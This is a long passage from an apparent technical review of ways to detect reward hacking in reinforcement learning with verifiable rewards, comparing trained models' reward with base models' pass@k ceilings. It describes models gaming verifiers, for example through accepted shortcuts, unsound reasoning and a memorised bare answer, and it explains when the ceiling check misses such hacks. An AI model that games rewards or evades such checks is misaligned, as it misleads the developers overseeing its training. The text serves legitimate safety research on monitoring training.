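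With a trusted grader, the ceiling depends on which answers are actually correct. At k = 8 in the list example, the ceiling stays at 0.90 for the first developer but falls to 0.34 for the second, so the check flags only the second. Her reward of 0.80 is 0.46 above the ceiling, which implies that at least 46% of her rollouts are hacks, close to the actual 50%.

However, this grader has judged only the base model's responses. Suppose training produces a new kind of response, absent from those samples. The training record and the ceiling would be the same whether that response was correct or a hack. Moya and colleagues' argument therefore applies again to the new responses, and only premise one connects the alarm to hacking. This limit is serious because developers most need to distinguish learning from hacking when responses are new.

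The trusted grader matters most on hard problems. Rao and colleagues derive the chance that an accepted response is wrong as

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε),

where α is the model's success rate and ε is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts. With ε at 1%, about 1% of accepted responses are wrong on a problem that the model solves half the time. The figure is 33% at a success rate of 2% and 95% at one in 2,000.

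Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect in code. They sampled each model at least 200 times on every problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and ran the accepted solutions against a much larger test suite. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the larger suite more often. The rate of false passes also rose with the number of tries, because models solved easy tasks early and later passes came from harder ones. Verifier-scored ceilings are therefore probably most inflated for weak base models at large k. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so regrading those tasks might remove most of the inflation.

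In mathematics, the choice of grader also affects the evidence for premise one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by RLVR. When only the final answer counted, the base model caught up as k grew. When another language model checked the reasoning, and both the reasoning and the answer had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on two recent sets of AIME competition problems. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that included many physics problems.

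They also ran the training themselves, after sampling the base model 64 times on each of about 17,000 training questions. On questions where all 64 samples were wrong, the share of correct answers rose during training, so the single-problem check would have flagged some of these questions. The proportion of those answers with sound reasoning also rose, but more slowly, so the flagged cases would probably have been a mixture of real learning and flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

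Whether flawed reasoning counts as hacking depends on the intended task. Gupta and Joshi treat a correct answer with flawed steps as a false positive only if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. A developer who wants only correct answers should not use a reasoning grader for the ceiling, because that grader would lower the ceiling without lowering the honest reward.

Even a perfect answer checker counts lucky guesses as correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that this distorts pass@k at large k when answers are numbers. If the answer is one of 1,000 equally likely integers, blind guessing has a 23% chance of finding it in 256 tries. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the fraction of problems on which at least a share τ of the responses are correct. A ceiling based on Cover@τ would exclude most guesses but also the rare correct solutions that honest training amplifies, so it would cause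 more false alarms.

### Auditing the trained model's own responses

Auditing the trained model's accepted responses requires no assumption about the base model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the reward-correctness gap as the average verifier reward minus the average score under a stricter check. If the verifier has no false negatives and the stricter check is accurate, this gap equals p_H.

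When hacks are common, a few random audits are enough to find one. In the list example, 62.5% of accepted responses are hacks, so the chance that five random audits find none is below 1%. If hacks were as rare as in the Occamy-1.0 audit, four in 4,352, a developer would need about 3,260 random audits for a 95% chance of finding one.

Audit results can also improve training. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues used them to estimate the direction of parameter change that would make hacks more likely. They removed the part of that direction that would affect the reward, then subtracted the rest from each update. Final correctness was 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter, which averaged 72 audits per run.

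A second score can help even if it is imperfect. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using one language model's score as the reward and giving less weight to responses that a second model scored differently. The trained model's training score was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO (0.549 versus 0.564), but its score from an independent judge was higher (0.317 versus 0.271).

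Auditors need evidence beyond the transcript. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged whether each of 40 agent runs contained reward hacking, using the task, the transcript and the outcome. It was right only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Four possible outcomes

In the digit experiment, whether the check catches the same hacked run depends on the grader and on k. If every prompt had the average starting success rate, the verifier's ceiling at k = 8 would be above 99.9%, so the final reward of 99.4% would not exceed it. With a trusted grader, the ceiling would be 94.6%, and the check would catch the hack. At k = 16, the trusted grader's ceiling would rise to 99.7%, and the check would miss the hack again.

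How much an alarm should worry a developer also depends on how common hacking is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, if 10% contain a serious hack and the check flags 60% of those and 20% of the clean ones, it raises 60 true alarms and 180 false ones. Because false alarms can outnumber true ones in this way, their causes matter as much as the causes of misses.

| | The model is hacking | The model is not hacking |
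|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Training has found a shortcut that the base model's samples did not contain, and it works on many problems the base model could not solve. | The model has learned a skill on some problems that helps it solve others, or k was too small to reveal what the base model could do. |
| **Silence** | The base model already used the shortcut, so the verifier counted it towards the ceiling, or the hacks add too little reward to pass the ceiling. | Training has made the model more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve within k tries. |

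## Comparisons of trained models with their base models

How often the ceiling check gives a false alarm depends on how far legitimate training raises a model's performance above the base model's. The most direct evidence comes from plots of pass@k for the same model before and after RLVR, measured on the same problems. A model's pass@1 can never exceed its own pass@k, so if the base model has the higher pass@k at some k, the trained model's pass@1 must also be below the base model's pass@k, and the problem-set check raises no alarm at that k.

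A trained model's average reward can be below the ceiling set by its base model's pass@k even when the trained model has the higher pass@k. For example, a trained model with a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@256 of 75% outperforms a base model whose pass@256 is 70%, but its average reward is still 30 points below the ceiling. Researchers have mostly argued about whether the base model catches up at equal k, which is a stronger condition than the problem-set check requires.

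### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used released models that other groups had trained from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The tests ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. For coding, they tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 programming problems, and DeepCoder-14B. For visual reasoning, they trained a Qwen2.5 vision model themselves on geometry problems.

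The base and trained versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples. The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.6, and most responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The largest k was typically between 128 and 1,024.

The curves crossed in the same way in all three areas. The trained model was ahead at k = 1, but the base model overtook it, usually within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME24 but still fell behind as k increased. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern, though without figures, for Magistral-medium, a near-frontier reasoning model from mid-2025, in slides for a later talk. At k beyond the crossing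 point, the problem-set check would not have flagged any of these models on these problems.

Accuracy on individual problems explains why the pass@k curves cross. After training, more Minerva problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero. On AIME24, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published extract from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, having lost four and gained one. The single-problem version of the check would have flagged that one gain.

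Yue and colleagues tried several changes that might have prevented the narrowing. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem in training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Adding a small KL penalty kept pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's closed only part of the gap in pass@k.

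Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. They sampled 16 responses from each model for two AIME24 problems. The trained model's responses had perplexities under the base model in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They conclude that the base model could already have written the trained model's responses.

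Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is an insensitive measure here because it averages over tokens. If the base model writes one 1,000-token solution a hundred times as often as another of the same length, their perplexities differ by less than half a percent. The test can show that the trained model's style isn't foreign to the base model, but not that the base model would produce a given solution within 256 tries.

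The comparison with distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one, is more convincing. A seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve, while a model trained by RLVR from the same base did not. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens a model's range of ability.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison using one base model and one dataset. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or raised pass@256 on six mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning was ahead at k = 1 (40.8% to 36.0%) but behind at k = 256 (55.2% to 66.9%). A developer who adds a stronger model's solutions partway through a training run should therefore measure the ceiling again, because the earlier measurement no longer applies.

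### The room below the ceiling

Hacks could add as much reward as the sampling efficiency gap (the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1) before the problem-set version of the check raised an alarm.

To compare algorithms by this gap, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH dataset and held back another 821 for testing. The base model's pass@256 was 67.2% on the training problems and 69.1% on the test problems. The table gives the gaps calculated from their published scores.

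| Algorithm | Pass@1, training problems | Gap, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Gap, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.9 | 57.3 | 10.2 | 58.9 |
| ReMax | 24.4 | 42.8 | 23.8 | 45.3 |
| PPO | 27.2 | 40.0 | 26.8 | 42.3 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.2 | 39.0 | 28.0 | 41.1 |
| RLOO | 28.6 | 38.6 | 28.1 | 41.0 |
| DAPO | 31.4 | 35.8 | 26.5 | 42.6 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 26.1 | 41.1 | 25.1 | 44.0 |
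| GRPO, 300 steps | 33.6 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 42.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 42.5 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 40.8 |

Yue and colleagues emphasise that the gap stayed above 40 points for all six algorithms, which was true only on the test problems. On the training problems, which the ceiling check uses, the gap was smaller for every algorithm and shrank quickly as training went on. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems and by only 3.2 on the test problems. Comparisons on test problems therefore make the training reward look further from the ceiling than it is.

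Even so, after 450 steps, hacks could have added up to 24.7 points without being detected by the problem-set version of the check at k = 256. Hacks would add that much if they passed every time on 494 of the 2,000 training problems and the model otherwise always failed those problems. It would also take 43% of the rollouts that still failed becoming hacks. At step 150, hacks could have added up to 41.1 points undetected.

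At the pace of the last 150 steps, the training reward would have reached the 67.2% ceiling after roughly another 420 steps. But the trained model's pass@256 on the training problems had fallen from 66.3% to 64.3% between steps 150 and 450. Since pass@1 can't exceed pass@256, the reward could have legitimately reached the ceiling only if the model had recovered lost solutions or found new ones.

### Problems gained and lost

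The single-problem check depends on which problems a model gains, and an average can hide that. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither ever passed. A question is "gained" if only the trained model passed it and "lost" if only the base model did. Most models got between 1,024 and 8,192 tries per question, depending on the benchmark, and OLMo-2 got 256.

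| Trained model | Both passed | Gained | Lost | Neither passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
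| OVR-7B (visual mathematics) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are luck, because a question that a model solves about once in k tries may be solved in one set of k samples and not in the next. But if training had changed nothing, luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so the consistent excess of losses suggests that training narrowed the set of questions the models can solve.

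The gains show how often the single-problem check might flag honest training, since each gain would be a false alarm if the accepted answers are correct. Version 2 of ProRL passed at least once on 48 of the 841 questions where its base model never did, or 5.7%. The share was between 1.6% and 4.4% for the other five models in the first six rows, and 12% for OLMo-2, which had far fewer tries. These figures come from benchmark questions and a generous number of tries for the trained model, so they are only a rough guide to a training run.

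Wu and colleagues also published pass@k curves for 15 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. ProRL's training data included Reasoning Gym puzzles, so these curves are closer to the conditions of the ceiling check than curves from most benchmarks. The trained model's pass@1 exceeds the base model's pass@256 on three of the 15 tasks. All three are graph-colouring tasks, which require colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour.

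| Task | Trained model's pass@1 | Base model's pass@256 | Smallest k tested at which the base model catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 88.1% | 28.7% | 4,096 |
| Graph colouring, hard set | 96.0% | 90.1% | 1,024 |
| Graph colouring, 15 points | 100% | 94.1% | 512 |
| Family relationships | 84.0% | 90.0% | 64 |
| Palindrome generation | 92.3% | 100% | 64 |
| Dice probabilities | 18.0% | 36.0% | 64 |

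The three alarms are very probably false, because a program can check a colouring completely by comparing the two ends of every link. On the 20-point task, the reward is 59 points above the ceiling, more than many real hacks would add, so a large excess over the ceiling does not prove hacking.

Wu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for gains like this. The base model may already get each small step right some of the time, and training may make it more reliable at getting them all right in one response. Or the model may have learned to write answers in the form the verifier accepts. Base models often gave answers in the wrong format, such as a fraction in a different notation, so they clarified the prompts and broadened the answer extraction before measuring. Without these changes, the base model's scores would have been lower and false alarms more likely.

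The number of problems that the base model solves but the trained model doesn't can also grow during training. When Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. At step 30, the model solved 13 problems that the base model had failed, and failed 22 that the base model had solved. By step 300, those counts were 5 and 61.

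*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) attributes most such losses to problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but would probably solve within a few hundred tries. It reports that ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 of these problems per run. A variant that kept the trained model close to the base model on problems with no early successes lost 91. Its pass@256 on Omni-MATH test problems was 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

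The paper counts 654 lost problems in this one category but only 201 in total, and doesn't explain the difference. On two benchmarks, its pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although it describes them as new measurements. The paper is therefore weak evidence that anyone has independently reproduced the narrowing.

Narrowing does not always occur, either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 figures come from 128 problems, so the rise is about three problems. The 94.5% comes from the earliest checkpoint, which had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so it is not the base model's ceiling.

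Bangera and Gupta also looked for signs of sharpening in the model's internal activations. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from these activations. The probes worked about equally well at every checkpoint. A probe trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones succeeded at the final answer but did little better than chance in the intermediate steps. This fits the view that training changed which answers the model gives more than how it represents errors, at least for one small model on easy arithmetic.

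### Lucky guesses

In all these comparisons, right answers reached by bad reasoning may inflate the base model's pass@k. To test for this, Yue and colleagues checked by hand the solutions to the hardest problems, which they defined as those a model had solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. For the trained model, 23 of 25 did.

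The AIME24 check excluded problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven of these, each in less than 5% of its attempts. Excluding one ambiguous case, it had a sound solution for five of the other six. The trained model had sound solutions for four of six problems. In visual reasoning, each model had sound solutions for seven of eight.

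These checks show that the base model's successes are not all guesses, but the samples are small and the standard is lenient. In one of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. The final method is valid, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

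Wen and colleagues argue that correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning distort the comparison. DAPO-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems under their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. An eight-billion-parameter reasoning model checked each solution several times, and they drew separate curves for solutions that passed at least one check, most checks or all of them. DAPO-32B's lead was larger on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones. The base model could not have memorised the 2025 answers, because those problems appeared after its training data ended.

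This is good evidence that RLVR can improve reasoning in ways that answer-only pass@k misses, but it is less clear that the base model lacks the ability altogether. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the grader may reject a terse but valid solution. They also acknowledge that the grader sometimes gives conflicting verdicts on the same solution. They found no such advantage on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO's training covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

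They attribute the improvement to sound reasoning reaching the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 30%, and a fifth of responses use sound reasoning. The average reward is then 0.42. With large groups, GRPO gives sound responses an average advantage of about +0.97 and unsound ones about −0.24, so training favours sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only answers.

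A hack can reverse this. If the unsound responses in the same calculation instead used a shortcut that the verifier always accepted, their average advantage would be about +0.14, and that of the sound responses would be about −0.57. Wen and colleagues recognise that their assumption can fail when a model's biases happen to produce right answers, and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

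Wen and colleagues also present coding results, since a program that must pass tests is harder to get right by guessing. They found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench at values of k up to 1,024. Wu and colleagues compared the same two models with 2,048 tries and found the base model ahead by one problem on each of two versions. The base model may have caught up between 1,024 and 2,048 tries, or the two studies' results may differ because of their test settings. A small lead for the trained model at equal k doesn't imply that its pass@1 would exceed the base model's pass@k.

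### Evidence from the training problems

Most of these comparisons use test problems and open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Many of the training runs were short or confined to one subject. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model could surpass its base model with much longer training. Their measurements on training problems cover one base model and at most 450 steps.

Yue and colleagues sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1.0 during training but measured pass@k at 0.6, so even those measurements are not quite what the check would use. A developer would need to measure the ceiling under the same settings as the logged reward, because temperature affects both models' success rates and may affect them differently.

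The comparisons are also more informative about false alarms than about missed hacks. The researchers mostly chose models that developers had released as successes and did not try to include runs with known hacking. The curves can therefore show how high reward tends to go without hacking, but not how often a hacked run would exceed the ceiling.

The training records in Wen and colleagues come closest to showing silent failures directly. Wen and colleagues classed a training question as easy if the base model had answered it correctly at least once in 64 tries. After 180 training steps, the trained model answered most of these easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its correct answers still used flawed reasoning. The single-problem check at k = 64 could not have flagged any of these questions, because the base model had answered each one correctly at least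 once.

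## Training experiments in which reward passes the ceiling without a hack

In comparisons of finished models, most stay below their base model's ceiling. Other experiments track problems that the base model never solved, and some of these become solvable during training with no reported hacking. The single-problem version of the check would raise a false alarm on each problem that becomes solvable this way. The whole-set version raises false alarms less often, and mainly when nearly all the training problems are of one unfamiliar kind.

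### Following unsolved problems through training

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or full passes, over about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem in each epoch. Before training and at six checkpoints, they also sampled the model 256 times on each of 976 problems from three other benchmarks.

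The base model failed every try on 265 of those problems. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. By epoch 20 it solved 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. The trained model solved 134 of the 265 at one or more of the six checkpoints.

Luck in sampling could explain many of these gains, and Chen and colleagues calculate how likely that is. If a problem's success rate has not changed, each correct answer is equally likely to fall in the set of samples drawn before training or the set drawn after it, so the chance that all c of them fall in the second is

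C(256, c) / C(512, c).

This is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 70 problems gained by epoch 2, 43 had one correct answer, 24 had two to four, and three had five or more.

An unchanged model would produce much the same pattern. If all low success rates were equally common, about 35 of 70 such problems would have one correct answer, 31 would have two to four, and four would have five or more. If rates close to zero were more common, the split could be nearer 50, 18 and one. The total is also unsurprising, because the base model had solved at least 61 other problems exactly once, so sampling it again without training would probably have solved 30 or more additional problems.

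Chen and colleagues see problems answered correctly several times as better evidence of learning, but their test treats each problem separately, and a few such problems are likely to occur by chance among hundreds. They also scored only final answers and accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was right, so some successes may be guesses. Whether the successes come from luck or learning hardly matters for the ceiling check, because the alarm would be false in both cases.

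The whole-set version of the check would probably not have raised a false alarm at any large k. Between epochs 5 and 20, the training reward rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500, a test set from the same dataset, stayed at around 72%. The base model's scores on MATH-500 were 76.2% at k = 2, 83.8% at k = 4 and 96.2% at k = 256. If its scores on the training problems were similar, the final reward would have caused a false alarm at k = 2 but not at k = 4.

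Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found gains that are much harder to attribute to luck. They tried to make zero-pass problems learnable in three rounds of training. In each round, they sampled the model 256 times per training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 solutions to such problems, written by a stronger model, and ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen by difficulty.

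The experiment used five base models of seven or eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, they failed to solve 538 problems in 256 tries per problem, counting each model's failures separately. After training, the models could solve 226 of these (42%). Only 38 problems went from solved to unsolved, too few for luck to explain most of the gains.

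Cai and colleagues also give counts for the training problems, which matter most for the ceiling check. For three of the Qwen models, 142 of 262 zero-pass training problems became solvable, and 24 problems that had been solvable became unsolvable.

Reinforcement learning alone does not explain these gains, because the teacher's solutions could introduce methods the base model lacked. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Cai and colleagues checked only final answers, so they did not rule out guessing.

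Some of the base models' ceilings may have been too low as well. The eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on a single try and 15% of MATH-500. Wu and colleagues measured 31% on AIME 2024 and 85% on MATH-500 for a DeepSeek model with less than a fifth as many parameters. If a token limit cut off the larger model's answers, it may have gained some of the 39 problems just by writing shorter answers.

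Recomputing the ceiling after each round would have helped more with some models than with others. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of zero-pass training problems fell from 113 to 41 in the first round and hardly changed afterwards, so recomputing the ceiling after that round would have removed most of the issue. For Qwen3-8B, the number fell more steadily, from 88 to 71, then 58, then 48. The whole-set version of the check would not have raised an alarm on the test problems, because every trained model's pass@1 was below its base model's pass@256 on all three benchmarks.

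### Unfamiliar puzzles and long training

The largest gap between reward and ceiling comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces DELTA, a set of programming problems for testing whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. Some problems come from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen it in pre-training. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours.

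Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family in 128 tries each. GRPO made no progress when the reward required a program to pass every test case. Sun and colleagues therefore started with a reward for the share of test cases passed, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then jumped, and the trained model went on to solve all 100 test puzzles.

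A developer training only on this family would have seen a reward of nearly 100% against a ceiling of zero, so both versions of the check would have flagged the run. The sudden jump would have made hacking look even more likely, because a newly discovered shortcut can raise reward just as quickly.

The gain probably did not come from a hack. The verifier ran each program, and the trained model succeeded on puzzles outside its training set, so it could not have relied on memorised answers. But the evaluation used the same kind of test cases as the training, with no stricter grader, so it would have missed a weakness shared by all the test suites.

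Even here, the base model's true success rate may not have been zero. With no successes in 12,800 tries, the 95% upper bound on its average rate is about 0.023%. Each training step used 768 rollouts, so a rate that high would have produced a success roughly every six steps. Ordinary GRPO failed, which suggests the true rate was lower.

The recipe failed on a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, where the success rate stayed at zero throughout. Training on a set of 6,000 problems about simulating bouncing balls needed no partial credit, because the base model already solved a few of the easier ones. Reward on that set stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% at around step 200.

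The best-known claim that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities comes from ProRL, a 2025 recipe for unusually long training runs. ProRL penalizes KL divergence from a reference model, which it resets periodically. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that ProRL's developers reported solutions that sampling the base model could not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had struggled. Tu and colleagues also warn that many reported gains shrink when the base model gets as many tries as the trained one.

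Wu and colleagues gave both models the same number of tries. In their comparison, version 2 of ProRL gained 39 of the 705 zero-pass problems outside mathematics (5.5%) and 9 of the 136 within it (6.6%). Because these rates are similar, less familiar subjects may cause more false alarms mainly because they contain more zero-pass problems.

There is also some evidence that the gains reflect better reasoning. On the olympiad problems newly solved after ProRL training, the trained model assigned higher probability to other models' solutions than the base model did. Perplexity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 for solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and from 1.65 to 1.38 for solutions by Claude Sonnet 4. Learning only to trick the verifier would not obviously cause this change, though the comparison covers only a handful of problems.

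### How sharpened steps carry a whole solution past the ceiling

Training can push reward past the ceiling on a long problem just by making each step more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.5^12, or about 0.02%, and its pass@256 is about 6%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 0.9, the model solves the problem 28% of the time on a single try. The base model's pass@k reaches 28% only when k is about 1,360.

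The table repeats the calculation for problems of different lengths.

| Steps | Base model, one try | Base model, k = 16 | Base model, k = 256 | Trained model, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 64.4% | 100% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 0.39% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 43.0% |
| 12 | 0.024% | 0.39% | 6.1% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 0.02% | 0.39% | 18.5% |

The trained model exceeds the ceiling even on four-step problems at k = 16, and on problems with ten or more steps at k = 256. The gap doesn't grow indefinitely with problem length, because the trained model also fails more often on longer problems.

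This example requires no new skill, and the change is small when measured by KL divergence. The bound given earlier allows a rise from 0.02% to 28% with a divergence of less than two nats.

Wang and colleagues tested this mechanism with four invented systems of algebra, including a cipher for distances and a simplified version of the Enigma machine. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps on 12,800 problems that each needed one operation, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five operations.

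Of the test problems that a base model failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. The probability of getting every step right predicted success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

The models are unlikely to have guessed or memorised the answers. An Enigma answer has three letters, so a blind guess would be right about once in 17,576 tries, and the models had never trained on multi-step problems. Because those problems were not in the training set, the experiment does not measure training reward on zero-pass problems. But if a developer mixed short and long problems in one training set, the same improvement would probably cause false alarms on the long ones.

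The independence assumption is a simplification, because a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better than the product of its step success rates, which would raise the ceiling. The product is more accurate when one early mistake ruins everything after it. Agents that use tools may be especially prone to this kind of false alarm, because one task can take dozens of dependent actions, but this is an extrapolation, since all of these experiments used single written responses.

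### How learning reaches problems that gave no reward

GRPO gets no gradient from a problem while every rollout on it fails, so improvement has to begin on other problems. In the 12-step example, a group of eight rollouts contains a success about once in 512 visits. Suppose training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step from 0.5 to 0.7. The model then solves the long problem 1.4% of the time, and a group of eight contains a success about once in every nine or ten visits. GRPO can then improve the model's success rate by training on the long problem directly.

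How much this helps depends on what the problems have in common. Sun and colleagues tested two ways of preparing a model for the colour-sequence puzzles, both starting with the same basic puzzles. The model solved nearly all of the target puzzles when it was next trained to recognise more general patterns of colours. It never did well on them when it was instead trained to read the colours as binary numbers and compare them with a threshold. The two intermediate problem families were about equally difficult, so the difference in results probably came from how closely each family resembled the target puzzles.

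The bouncing-ball problems show a similar effect. After training on separate skills, such as handling a moving container and handling gravity, the model solved 60–70% of some problems that combined them, up from almost none. It still failed on problems that required a different kind of insight, such as recognising that a ball's path would repeat perfectly.

A model can also learn from failures alone. Unlike GRPO, some algorithms penalize wrong answers even when every rollout fails. This shifts probability from the sampled wrong answers to all other answers, including correct ones. When Chen and colleagues updated a model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, the model's pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The argument that there is no gradient without a success therefore doesn't apply to every form of RLVR.

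However, many of those problems were within the base model's reach. A model with a pass@256 of 90% on a problem still fails eight attempts in a row 93% of the time. Ordinary improvement on such problems may cause more false alarms than new abilities do.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Yang compared released models with their base models and found that training raised success rates on hard problems on average, though 2–3% of the problems fell to a success rate of zero. Among problems that a base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 tries, those that improved had their success rates rise by a median factor of two to seven, depending on the model. A problem with a base success rate of 0.4% has about a 36% chance of showing no successes in 256 samples. An improvement of that size would raise its success rate to between 0.8% and 2.8%,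 enough to produce an accepted rollout fairly soon.

The base model's success rate on a problem does not predict whether training will improve it. Yang describes two AIME 2024 problems that the same base model solved in 14 of 128 tries each. After ProRL training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none.

The checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the researchers first fine-tuned the same model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32. A model with less prior training may have more room to improve, and so trigger more false alarms from the ceiling check.

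### Memorised answers

A model that sees the same training problems many times may memorize the answers without learning how to solve the problems. In the run by Chen and colleagues, each problem got 160 rollouts in total. If an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 160 random guesses have about a 15% chance of including it. GRPO could then train the model to give that answer reliably, even though the model still couldn't solve a similar problem.

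*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) comes close to showing reward passing the ceiling without a hack. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten problems at each of three levels of difficulty. The hardest were those the model had failed in all eight initial tries. Some runs on these hardest problems improved accuracy on other problems, but many sharply reduced it. In the example the paper plots, the model moved much further from the base model before reaching high reward on the hard problem than on the easier ones.

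One geometry problem involved parallel lines and a marked angle of 130 degrees. The trained model wrote the answer, 40, with no reasoning, and the verifier accepted it. The paper calls this a shortcut. It could be a memorised answer or a guess that training made more frequent, and the reward would be the same in both cases.

As with other flawed reasoning, the response counts as a hack only if the developer wants the model to reach the answer by reasoning. Either way, the reward overstates what the model can do on new problems.

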